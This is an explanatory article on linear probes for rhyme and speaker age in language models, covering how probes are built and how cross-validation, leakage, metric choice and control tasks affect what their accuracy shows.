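# Linear probes for rhyme and speaker age in language models: what their accuracy does and does not show

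## What is a linear probe, and what does it read?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to predict some property of the text the model is processing. The probe is separate from the model and much smaller, often a single weighted sum, and training it leaves the model unchanged. Researchers treat the probe's accuracy as evidence about what information the vectors carry. They have probed for parts of speech, sentiment, truthfulness and many other properties. Rhyme and speaker age are a useful pair of cases because rhyme depends on sounds, which a text-only model never receives, and the text may never mention the speaker's age. Researchers have studied the two separately, so figures for one are not directly comparable with figures for the other.

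### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits "musical" into "mus" and "ical" (Liao and Shi, 2026, *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*). For each token, the model looks up a token embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The embedding depends only on the token, so "kite" gets the same one whether the word before it is "night" or "cough".

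The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, write the work of one layer as a sum (leaving out some rescaling):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ holds the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, one for each token, and $h_\ell$ holds the vectors that leave it. The MLP term transforms each token's vector by itself. The attention term lets words affect each other's vectors by bringing in a weighted mix of information from other positions in the text. A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for a token after a given layer. After the first layer, the hidden state at "kite" can already contain information about "night".

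In models that generate text from left to right, attention only reaches backwards. The hidden state at "night" therefore carries nothing about a "kite" that comes later, while the hidden state at the last token can draw on the whole text. (BERT, an older model from Google, attends in both directions.)

### What the probe has to predict

A probe needs labels, and the two properties get theirs in very different ways.

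Two words form a perfect rhyme if they share the stressed vowel and every sound after it, whatever the spelling, so "night" rhymes with "kite" but "cough" does not rhyme with "tough". Researchers often use a pronouncing dictionary to decide whether words rhyme. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of poems by language models, uses the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and so finds no rhymes for words missing from it. *Deep-speare* (2018), which presents a neural network that writes verse, lists "sire" and "ire" among the rhymes that the dictionary wrongly counts as non-rhymes. It also lists "queen" and "been", though these don't rhyme for the many Americans who pronounce "been" like "bin". Still, anyone can check the label for most pairs of common words.

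Speaker age is the age of the person whose words the model reads as text. Researchers usually divide it into bands, such as under 25, 25 to 50 and over 50, which group a 26-year-old with a 49-year-old but not with a 24-year-old. The labels may come from the speakers themselves, for instance from their profiles, in which case some will be wrong or out of date. Or whoever generated the text may have invented the age, by asking a language model to write as a 70-year-old. A probe that recovers that label has recovered the generator's idea of how a 70-year-old writes. Neither kind of label can be checked the way a rhyme can. Some 60-year-olds write just like 30-year-olds, so even a perfect reader of genuine texts would get some labels wrong.

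### How researchers build and score a probe

The procedure is short. Liao and Shi's rhyme experiment follows it closely and supplies the details.

1. Label the texts. Liao and Shi compiled 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 pairs that do not. They kept only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, so that a shared ending such as the one in "procrastination" and "verification" could not give the answer away.
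2. Run the frozen model on each text. Frozen means that nobody changes the model's weights at any point.
3. Save one vector per text. Liao and Shi took the hidden state at the last token, and did so at six depths in the model.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector, using only part of the data. They used 80%.
5. Score the classifier on the texts held out from the fitting. They repeated the split ten times and averaged the results.

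Only accuracy on the held-out texts is useful as evidence, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples perfectly, however arbitrary the labels, when each vector has more numbers than there are examples. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, is a list of 4,096 numbers, while the training set has only 320 pairs (80% of 400).

For a yes-or-no property the usual classifier is logistic regression:

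$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $h$ comes from the model. The weights $w$, one for each number in $h$, and the single number $b$ belong to the probe. The sigmoid maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability.

Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, and training produced $w = (1.5, -0.5, 2)$ and $b = -1$. If the model's vector for "night, kite" is $(0.8, 0.4, 0.6)$, the weighted sum is $1.2 - 0.2 + 1.2 = 2.2$. Adding $b$ gives a score of 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the probe predicts a rhyme. If the vector for "cough, tough" is $(0.2, 0.6, 0.1)$, the sum is $0.3 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.2$, the score is $-0.8$ and the probability is about 0.31, so the probe predicts no rhyme. Both predictions are correct, which gives an accuracy of 100%, but two pairs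 are too few for a reliable estimate.

Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the correct labels as probable as possible. The loss on each example is $-\ln$ of the probability the probe gave to the true label. For "night, kite", the loss is 0.26 with its true label and would be 1.46 if the label were "no rhyme". The total loss is a convex function of the weights, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. To predict one of several age bands, the probe uses one row of weights per band and a softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To predict age in years, researchers drop the sigmoid and fit an ordinary linear regression.

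### Which vector?

A 32-layer model produces 1,600 hidden state vectors for a 50-token text, one for each token at each layer. The simplest kind of probe takes only one of these vectors as input, so the researcher has to choose a token position and a layer.

A probe commonly reads the hidden state at the last token, the average over all tokens (mean pooling), or the largest value that each coordinate reaches anywhere in the text (max pooling). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the trade-offs. The last token's hidden state can summarize the text because it comes after everything else. Averaging dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens. Taking the maximum keeps such a signal but is sensitive to outliers. The last-token summary also loses information, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling across the sequence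 can recover information that no single position retains.

In practice, no option is best on every dataset. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared mean probes with last-token probes on two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers of each. The mean probes generally scored higher on MOSAIC, a collection of datasets that includes news topics, banking queries and short biographies. The last-token probes generally scored higher on another collection, Neurons-In-A-Haystack. EleutherAI trained both kinds of probe with the same optimiser and procedure, so the reversal seems to come from the data. It also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. With eight heads (eight separate sets of weights), these mostly beat the mean probes, but they were not clearly better than the last-token probes on the haystack datasets, even though a last-token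 probe is a special case of an attention probe.

Other comparisons gave similar results. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental themes in sentences, while max pooling worked best for social and governance themes. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that averaging over the last five or ten tokens was about as good as using the last token alone on one dataset and often worse on another. *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to turn a sequence of hidden states into one vector.

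A probe fitted at one position may also fail at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token and then applied it to every token of a text. Max pooling over those scores made the results worse, but the paper notes that this is weak evidence against pooling because no direction had been fitted to all the tokens.

For a pair of words, the last token is a natural choice, because a left-to-right model has processed both words only by the end of the second. Signs of a speaker's age, such as slang or a mention of grandchildren, may be scattered over a long text, so averaging across tokens might work better. Given the results of the comparisons above, this is a guess until someone tests both methods on the data in question.

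A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. Liao and Shi's rhyme probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.8% a fifth of the way up the model and 74.9% at the top. Guessing would give 50%. At 0% depth, which they describe as the input embedding layer, the probe scored 72.5%. This is strange, because the last token's embedding can't contain information about the first word of the pair, and one word isn't enough to judge a rhyme. If the vector really is the embedding, the probe must have picked up something about the second word that happened to differ between the rhyming and non-rhyming pairs. The best layer scored only about seven points higher than the layer at 0% depth.

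### Why linear?

In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which are vectors that do not change with context. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) applied the idea to vectors for whole sentences, using sentences constructed to test for specific kinds of information about meaning. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. They called the classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure.

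Alain and Bengio had a good reason to keep the probe simple. A layer cannot add information about the input, since it has only the previous layer's output to work with. At best it keeps what was there. Yet their probes got better with depth: in ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. So a linear probe does not measure how much information a vector contains. It measures how much a single weighted sum can get at. (They were probing for the same classes that the network had learned to output, which may be why their curve rises all the way while the rhyme curve peaks early. A language model's top layer serves to predict the next token.)

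High accuracy from a more powerful probe is harder to interpret. Suppose a large neural network can recover the spelling of both words from a vector. With enough examples, it could learn English pronunciation and identify rhymes accurately, even if the language model had not worked them out. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it has much less capacity to do this. Some researchers disagree with the preference for linear probes. Belinkov cites an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a vector holds. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the language model has worked out the rhyme itself. A low score from a linear probe is weak evidence, however. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from it that a property is absent, since the model may encode the property in a form that no weighted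 sum can recover.

### Three claims

Suppose a probe predicts rhyme, or the speaker's age band, with 80% accuracy on held-out texts. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can predict it from these vectors, on unseen data, better than some stated baseline. The baseline matters because even an untrained network can improve a probe's accuracy. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, its random layers already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words, and researchers check for that with control tasks, in which they assign the labels at random.

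To say that the vector represents the property itself, and not just a correlate, is a stronger claim. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech, so a probe for one may succeed by detecting the other. Similarly, a probe for age might detect topic if the younger speakers in the data mostly write about school. The probe would still be accurate on new texts from the same source, but we would learn very little about age from that accuracy.

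A further claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that the information affects what the model writes. Belinkov attributes the difficulty of establishing this to the set-up. Researchers first train the model on its own task, then train the probe on a different one, and the second step doesn't involve the model's output. A vector may well carry a speaker's age through every layer without affecting the reply. To test whether it has an effect, researchers have to intervene by changing the vector and checking whether the output changes.

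## When can a cross-validated accuracy be trusted?

A held-out accuracy shows that a property is decodable only if it would be about the same on new texts from the same source. With a few hundred texts, chance can easily shift the accuracy by several percentage points, and some common ways of splitting the data inflate it by much more.

### Folds and repeated splits

A single split into training and test items leaves a lot to luck, since the test set may happen to contain easy items. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the items at random into k equal groups, or folds. They fit a probe on all the folds but one, score it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until each fold has served as the test set once. The result is the share of items that the probes label correctly:

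$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the probe that did not train on item $i$ labels it correctly, and 0 otherwise. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation on 2,300 characters, so each probe trains on 1,840 characters and predicts the pronunciation of the other 460.

Liao and Shi used repeated random splits, in which the test sets overlap and some items may never be tested. With ten draws of 20%, each pair has a $0.8^{10}$ chance, or about 11%, of never being tested, which would leave out around 43 of their 400 pairs.

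Both methods average over several probes with slightly different weights, so it isn't obvious which probe's accuracy the final number estimates. For ordinary linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved in *Cross-validation* (2021) that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fit to many training sets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the one model fit to the data at hand. The average is fine for a claim about what information a model's vectors carry, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to deploy one particular probe.

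### Why training accuracy is worthless

A linear probe on vectors of $d$ numbers has $d+1$ adjustable numbers of its own, the weights and $b$. Suppose we want it to give each of $n$ training items a score of our choosing, say $+1$ for "rhyme" and $-1$ for "no rhyme". We then need

$$w \cdot h_i + b = t_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

where $t_i$ is the score we want for item $i$. These are $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. They have a solution for every possible labelling if $n \le d+1$ and the points are in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points however we label them, provided they don't all lie on one line. With four points it can fail: if opposite corners of a square share a label, no line separates the two classes.

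The limit for the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B is 4,097 items, far more than Liao and Shi's 320 training pairs. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* gives an example from neuroscience of a meaningless training score. Its method finds weighted sums of brain measurements and of behavioural measurements that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 on the training data and −0.03 on the test data.

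Perfect separation also causes trouble for the fitting itself. If some set of weights separates the training items, doubling all the weights brings every probability closer to its label, so the loss keeps falling and the weights grow without end. Researchers prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, minimises

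$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the average loss over the $N$ training sentences $s_i$ with labels $y_i$, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. A larger $\alpha$ makes the probe fit the training sentences less closely, which often makes it more accurate on new ones. With a small $\alpha$ the probe can still fit almost any labels, so regularisation doesn't make training accuracy reliable evidence.

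Liao and Shi trained probes on random labels, found chance-level accuracy on held-out pairs, and concluded that their probes cannot memorise arbitrary labels. This doesn't follow, because a probe that had memorised all 320 random labels would also score at chance on new pairs.

### How large is the sampling error?

If a probe's true accuracy is $p$ and we test it on $n$ independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

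$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Independent test items | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.7 points |
| 80 | 5.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

A probe that gets 80% on 80 test items could easily have a true accuracy anywhere from 71% to 89% (two standard errors each way).

The formula describes the best case, since it treats the probe as fixed and ignores how results vary with the training set. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared it with simulations where he could measure the true accuracy on 10,000 fresh items. For a classifier with 75% accuracy and a dataset of 100 items, the formula puts 90% of results within about 7 points of the true accuracy. In his simulations, and on real brain images, the margin was closer to 10 points. With even fewer items,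 the estimate can be nearly useless. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment that drew 50 breast cancer patients from a set of 295, cross-validated a classifier on them, and used the remaining patients to measure its true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the cross-validated error was almost unrelated to the true error.

Averaging over ten random splits does not fully solve this. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is still realistically at least about 2.0 points, the value for 400 independent items. Ten test sets of 80 pairs give 800 predictions, and putting 800 into the formula gives only 1.4 points, but those predictions come from the same 400 pairs. If those pairs happen to be easier than rhymes in general, they are easier in every split, and reshuffling them will not reveal it. The probes aren't independent either, since any two training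 sets of 320 pairs drawn from the same 400 share about 256 pairs.

Repeating cross-validation with different splits makes the result depend less on any one split. *Prediction Errors in Learning Drug Response from Gene Expression Data* repeats ten-fold cross-validation ten times because, with under 100 samples, the result can depend heavily on which items fall into which fold. But Varoquaux found that even 50 repeated splits gave error bars only slightly smaller than those from testing one item at a time.

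The spread of scores across folds, which papers often report, is a poor guide to how far off the cross-validated accuracy may be. In an example by Bates and colleagues with 90 items and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss it only 10% of the time, they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide. The intervals were too narrow because each item is used for both training and testing, which correlates the fold scores. Bates and colleagues also cite a proof that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of the variance of its overall score.

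Comparisons between two probes on the same items are easier to trust, because an unusually easy set of items helps both. Liao and Shi's best layer beat the input embedding layer by about seven points, which is more than two standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent, each based on 400 independent pairs. Their best layer beat the next depth they tested by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

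### The cost of picking the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the highest score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which carries any information about rhyme, and we test a probe on 80 items at each. Every layer's true accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 5.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would on average lie about 2.07 standard errors above the mean:

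$$50 + 2.07 \times 5.6 \approx 62\%$$

A paper that reported only this layer would seem to have found rhyme in the model. Real layers are far from independent, because each adds to the output of the one before and researchers usually test them all on the same items. This makes the inflation smaller, but it is hard to tell by how much.

Varoquaux ran a test of this kind on brain scans. He swapped the labels in every second scanning session so the scans should no longer predict them, then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, the highest score was 71%.

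To avoid this, the researcher should choose the layer, the penalty and anything else that needs tuning inside the training folds, a procedure known as nested cross-validation:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Run a separate cross-validation on the remaining folds for every combination of layer and penalty.
3. Refit a probe with the best combination on all of those remaining folds.
4. Score it once on the outer fold.
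5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the scores.

The outer folds may end up with different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure and not layer 14, say. With five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers and four penalties, step 2 requires 3,200 fits, which is affordable for something as small as a linear probe. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* tried several validation methods on pure noise. Nested cross-validation and a plain train/test split stayed at chance whatever the sample size, while methods that let test data into the tuning gave scores that were too high. (Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a related method that estimates error bars.)

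The same goes for any other step that learns from the data. For example, researchers often rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting a probe, and they should compute the means and variances used for rescaling from the training folds alone.

It is better to show a probe's score at every layer than to name only the best layer when asking where in the model a property is most decodable. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares 49 sets of vectors from Google's Gemma-4-12B. Besides the peak, it reports the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak score and the range of layers that reach at least 95% of that score. Its probe for whether a speech sound is voiced peaks at layer 7, but layers 2 to 13 all do nearly as well.

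### When the same speaker is on both sides

The errors discussed so far come from having too few items. Adding more items of the same kind won't remove leakage, which occurs when the training set contains information about the test items that it wouldn't contain about new data.

In a dataset of 50 speakers, each with 20 utterances and an age-band label, splitting the utterances at random into five folds leaves a typical test utterance with about 15 others by the same speaker in the training set. If one 62-year-old keeps writing about her allotment and signs off with "cheers", the probe can learn that these habits go with "over 50". It can then label her other utterances correctly without having learned anything about how older people write.

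Averaging each speaker's vectors gives only 50 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can assign any age to any speaker. If a speaker's new utterances land near that speaker's old ones, the probe will score well, even if the researcher shuffled the ages among the speakers.

Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all of a speaker's utterances on the same side of the split. With five folds, the probe trains on 40 speakers and has to predict the ages of ten it has never seen. The price is that the 1,000 utterances no longer count as 1,000 independent cases. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the probe's successes on two utterances by the same speaker, the effective number of cases is

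$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 19\rho}$$

When the probe is either right about all of a speaker's utterances or wrong about all of them, $\rho = 1$ and there are effectively 50 independent cases. With $\rho = 0.5$ there are about 95. Since all 20 of a speaker's utterances have the same age label, it is safest to assume a number close to 50. At 80% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 1.3 if every utterance is treated as independent.

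Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured how much grouping the folds by person changes the estimated error. They trained classifiers to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the phone sensors of 30 people. With random folds, the error was about 2%, however many people they included. With grouped folds, it was 27% for two people and two folds, and fell to around 7% for 30 people and 30 folds. In a simulation where they could test both estimates on new subjects, the grouped estimate was much closer to the true error. They also reviewed 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phones and wearable sensors. About 45% had used random folds. Among the studies that gave usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with random folds and 13% with grouped ones. The studies also differed in other ways,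 so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

The Gemma study by Rahul and colleagues suggests how easily a probe can recognise a speaker. It used recorded speech and did not probe for age, so it is not evidence about speaker age in text. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each recording and trained a linear probe to identify the speaker. At layer 6 the probe was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. A probe can only identify speakers it was trained on, so the same speakers had to appear in both the training and test folds. The researchers therefore say that the score measures how separable the known speakers are, not how well the probe would recognise new ones.

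The probes for speaker sex and dialect region were tested only on speakers who were not in the training data. The dialect probe scored only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where always guessing the most common region would score 0.03. With random folds, a probe could have identified the speaker and inferred the region from that, because each speaker has only one dialect region. The same problem would apply to a probe for speaker age.

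In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, Max Little argues that grouped folds can help detect a confound but cannot remove it. He adds that holding out a whole person may deprive the classifier of part of the pattern it needs, making the grouped score too low. This could happen with 50 speakers, of whom perhaps six are over 50. He suggests running both grouped and ungrouped splits and investigating if the scores disagree. A large gap is a warning, though it doesn't identify the cause. Still, the score on new speakers is the relevant one for a claim about age in general rather than about these 50 people.

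The right grouping depends on the claim. If researchers generated the texts from templates, all texts from one template belong in the same fold. In *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets*, Kakouros, Kocharov and Räsänen (2026) kept each family on one side of the split in one collection of recordings. In another, they held out an entire recording location at a time, which tests whether the classifier works at a new location.

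### When the same word is on both sides

Word pairs can also leak information from the training set to the test set when they share a word. Suppose "night" appears in nine rhyming pairs and one non-rhyming pair in the training set. A probe can learn that pairs with "night" usually rhyme, and it will be right about most test pairs that contain the word. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) investigated this problem in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, for classifiers that predict how two words are related in meaning. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on (animal, cat), (animal, dog) and (animal, pig) and then accepts any pair that starts with "animal".

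Liao and Shi's rhyme probe may have done so well at the input embedding layer because it memorised words that appeared in both the training and test folds. They don't mention grouping by word when they describe their random splits. The result could also arise because the rhyming and non-rhyming lists contain different kinds of words. Grouping the folds by word could help distinguish these explanations, because a probe that had only memorised words would fall to chance on new ones.

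Grouping is harder for pairs than for speakers, since each pair belongs to two words. *RankAlign* (2025) treats the words as points in a network and the pairs as links, then divides the network in two and discards the pairs that link the two parts. Its random split had 3,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, while the split without shared words had 2,676 and 419. For rhyme, it is easier to assign the words to folds first, keeping "night", "kite" and "white" together, then build the rhyming and non-rhyming pairs within each fold.

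When a probe is tested on new words, the inner folds used for tuning also need to hold out whole words. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) found that when the tuning set shared words with the training set, tuning rewarded memorisation and the final classifier did worse on new words.

*HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of word pairs, cites the view that random splits are closer to real life, where people usually meet new combinations of words they already know. That may be a good reason to use them if the aim is a useful classifier, but it is a much weaker one if the aim is to find out whether the vectors carry rhyme, because a probe can learn that "night" often rhymes in one dataset without learning to recognize rhyme.

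### Which score, and compared with what?

Suppose that of 1,000 utterances, 700 come from speakers aged 25 to 50, 200 from younger speakers and 100 from older ones. Always answering "25 to 50" would be right 70% of the time. A probe with 73.5% accuracy beats this majority baseline by only 3.5 points, even though random guessing among the three age bands would give 33%.

Balanced accuracy makes the weakness easier to see. It is the average of the accuracies within each class, so every class counts equally. If the probe gets 665 of the 700 middle utterances right (95%), 60 of the 200 younger ones (30%) and 10 of the 100 older ones (10%), its ordinary accuracy is 73.5%, but its balanced accuracy is

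$$\frac{95 + 30 + 10}{3} = 45\%$$

The majority baseline now gets 33%. The probe has learned something, but it misses nine out of ten older speakers' utterances.

Many probing papers, including the studies of Chinese characters and of Gemma, report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score of a class combines the share of its members that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all classes. A class that the probe never predicts scores zero, so the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common class, has a very low macro-F1 when there are many classes. Macro-F1 is therefore not the percentage of correct answers.

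For a yes-or-no property such as rhyme, AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen rhyming pair a higher score than a randomly chosen non-rhyming pair. Chance is 0.5. If two rhyming pairs score 2.0 and 0.4 and two non-rhyming pairs score 1.0 and −0.5, the rhyming pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 10 to every score would make the probe classify every pair as rhyming, and its accuracy would drop to 50%, but the AUC would not change because the ranking would stay the same. AUC needs error bars as much as accuracy does. The spread across folds understates the true error, so *Validating the validation* adapted Varoquaux's simulations to AUC.

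When the probe predicts age in years, the natural score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual age. The baseline is to predict the median age for everyone. For five speakers aged 20, 25, 30, 40 and 70, the median is 30 and the baseline's mean absolute error is 13 years, so a probe that is off by nine years on average does better than the baseline. In a dataset of students aged 18 to 24, an error of two years might be no better than the baseline.

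## Has the probe found the property, or memorised the labels?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much accuracy a probe could gain by memorising the labels of words such as "night". The method is to train the probe on a second task that it can solve only by memorising labels.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe reads the hidden state of one word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawing the tags in roughly the proportions found in real text. If "dog" is assigned "past-tense verb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences gets that label, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

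The labels follow no pattern across words, so learning the label for "dog" is no help with "cat". The probe has to work out from the hidden state which word it is looking at, then recall that word's label. It cannot do this for a word that was missing from the training set. If a share $s$ of the test words also occurs in training, and guessing is right with probability $c$, the best accuracy the probe can expect is

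$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, for example, the ceiling is 95.5%.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for linear probes and for small neural networks with one or two hidden layers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
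| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost tied on the real task, but the larger networks also get over 92% on the control task, where the labels have nothing to do with language. They could therefore have memorised the real tags too, though this doesn't prove that they did. That makes their 97.3% weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, although the linear probe can also memorise a lot.

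The probes also made different errors. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often correctly tagged it as a singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detects signs of plurality and of a proper name separately, then combines them. If so, the larger probe computes part of its answer itself rather than extracting it all from ELMo.

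They tried several ways to make the larger probes memorise less. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it hardly helped. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, presumably because the real task has patterns that a probe can learn from a few examples.

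But someone who accepts only the most selective probe can miss information that the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type had a fixed target, which was the word itself, the first word or the last word. A one-hidden-layer probe got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the nearest thing to a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but got only 89.0% on the real task. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the bilinear probe got 91.0% and the one-hidden-layer probe 90.5%, but a probe with two hidden layers got 92.8%. They concluded that the bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

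### Comparing layers

Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity, a strong clue to part of speech, is easier to read there.

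They also probed an untrained network that ran on top of ELMo's word embeddings. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as for ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned next to nothing about part of speech. But the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6, which means its probe was much better at memorising and could have relied more on recognising words.

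However, ELMo's second layer has higher selectivity than the first only because its control accuracy is lower (65.2%, compared with 71.2%). A layer that made words harder to tell apart would gain selectivity even if it held no more information about grammar than the layer before. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

### Selectivity in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They trained one set of probes to predict a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and another to predict its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share.

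For inflection, the linear probes were at least 90% accurate at every layer in most languages, and selectivity was 40 to 60 percentage points. For lemmas, linear accuracy in the early layers was 80% to 100%, but selectivity was close to zero in every language. Nearly every word form has only one lemma, so the lemma task, like the control task, is mostly a matter of recognising the word and looking up its label. We should expect low selectivity for any property that the word alone determines and that follows no pattern across words, so the near-zero figure doesn't mean that the vectors lack information about which word they belong to.

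High selectivity is evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't come from memorising labels word by word, but it does not show that the model uses the property. A control task tests the probe without changing the model or examining what it writes. Li and Subramani therefore go too far when they conclude that the models memorise lexical relationships but learn general rules for inflection. They say themselves that their classifiers detect only correlations, not causal mechanisms. A selective probe for the past tense may only be detecting the ending "-ed", because a correlated feature that holds across many words raises selectivity as much as the property itself would.

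### Four baselines

Researchers use several kinds of random baseline, and it's easy to confuse them because each replaces something with noise. They answer different questions:

| Baseline | Vectors | Labels | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Real | Random for each example | Could luck or a mistake in the procedure produce this score? |
| Random vectors | A fixed random vector for each word | Real | Is it enough to know which word it is? |
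| Random weights | From an untrained model | Real | Did training the model make a difference? |
| Control task | Real | Random for each word type | How well can the probe do by memorising? |

Shuffling the labels, as in Liao and Shi's random-label test, can give two occurrences of "night" different labels, so the test cannot detect memorisation. But if a probe scores well above chance on shuffled labels, information has leaked from the test data, for instance because the researcher used that data to pick the best layer. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a probe can score by luck.

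Random vectors keep the real labels but remove everything the model has contributed except the identity of the word. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could do well on random vectors just by learning each word's usual tag. If a probe on real hidden states scores no higher, there is no reason to think it found anything beyond word identity. (If every occurrence gets a new random vector, the probe can't even recognise words, and the baseline only catches mistakes and lopsided classes.)

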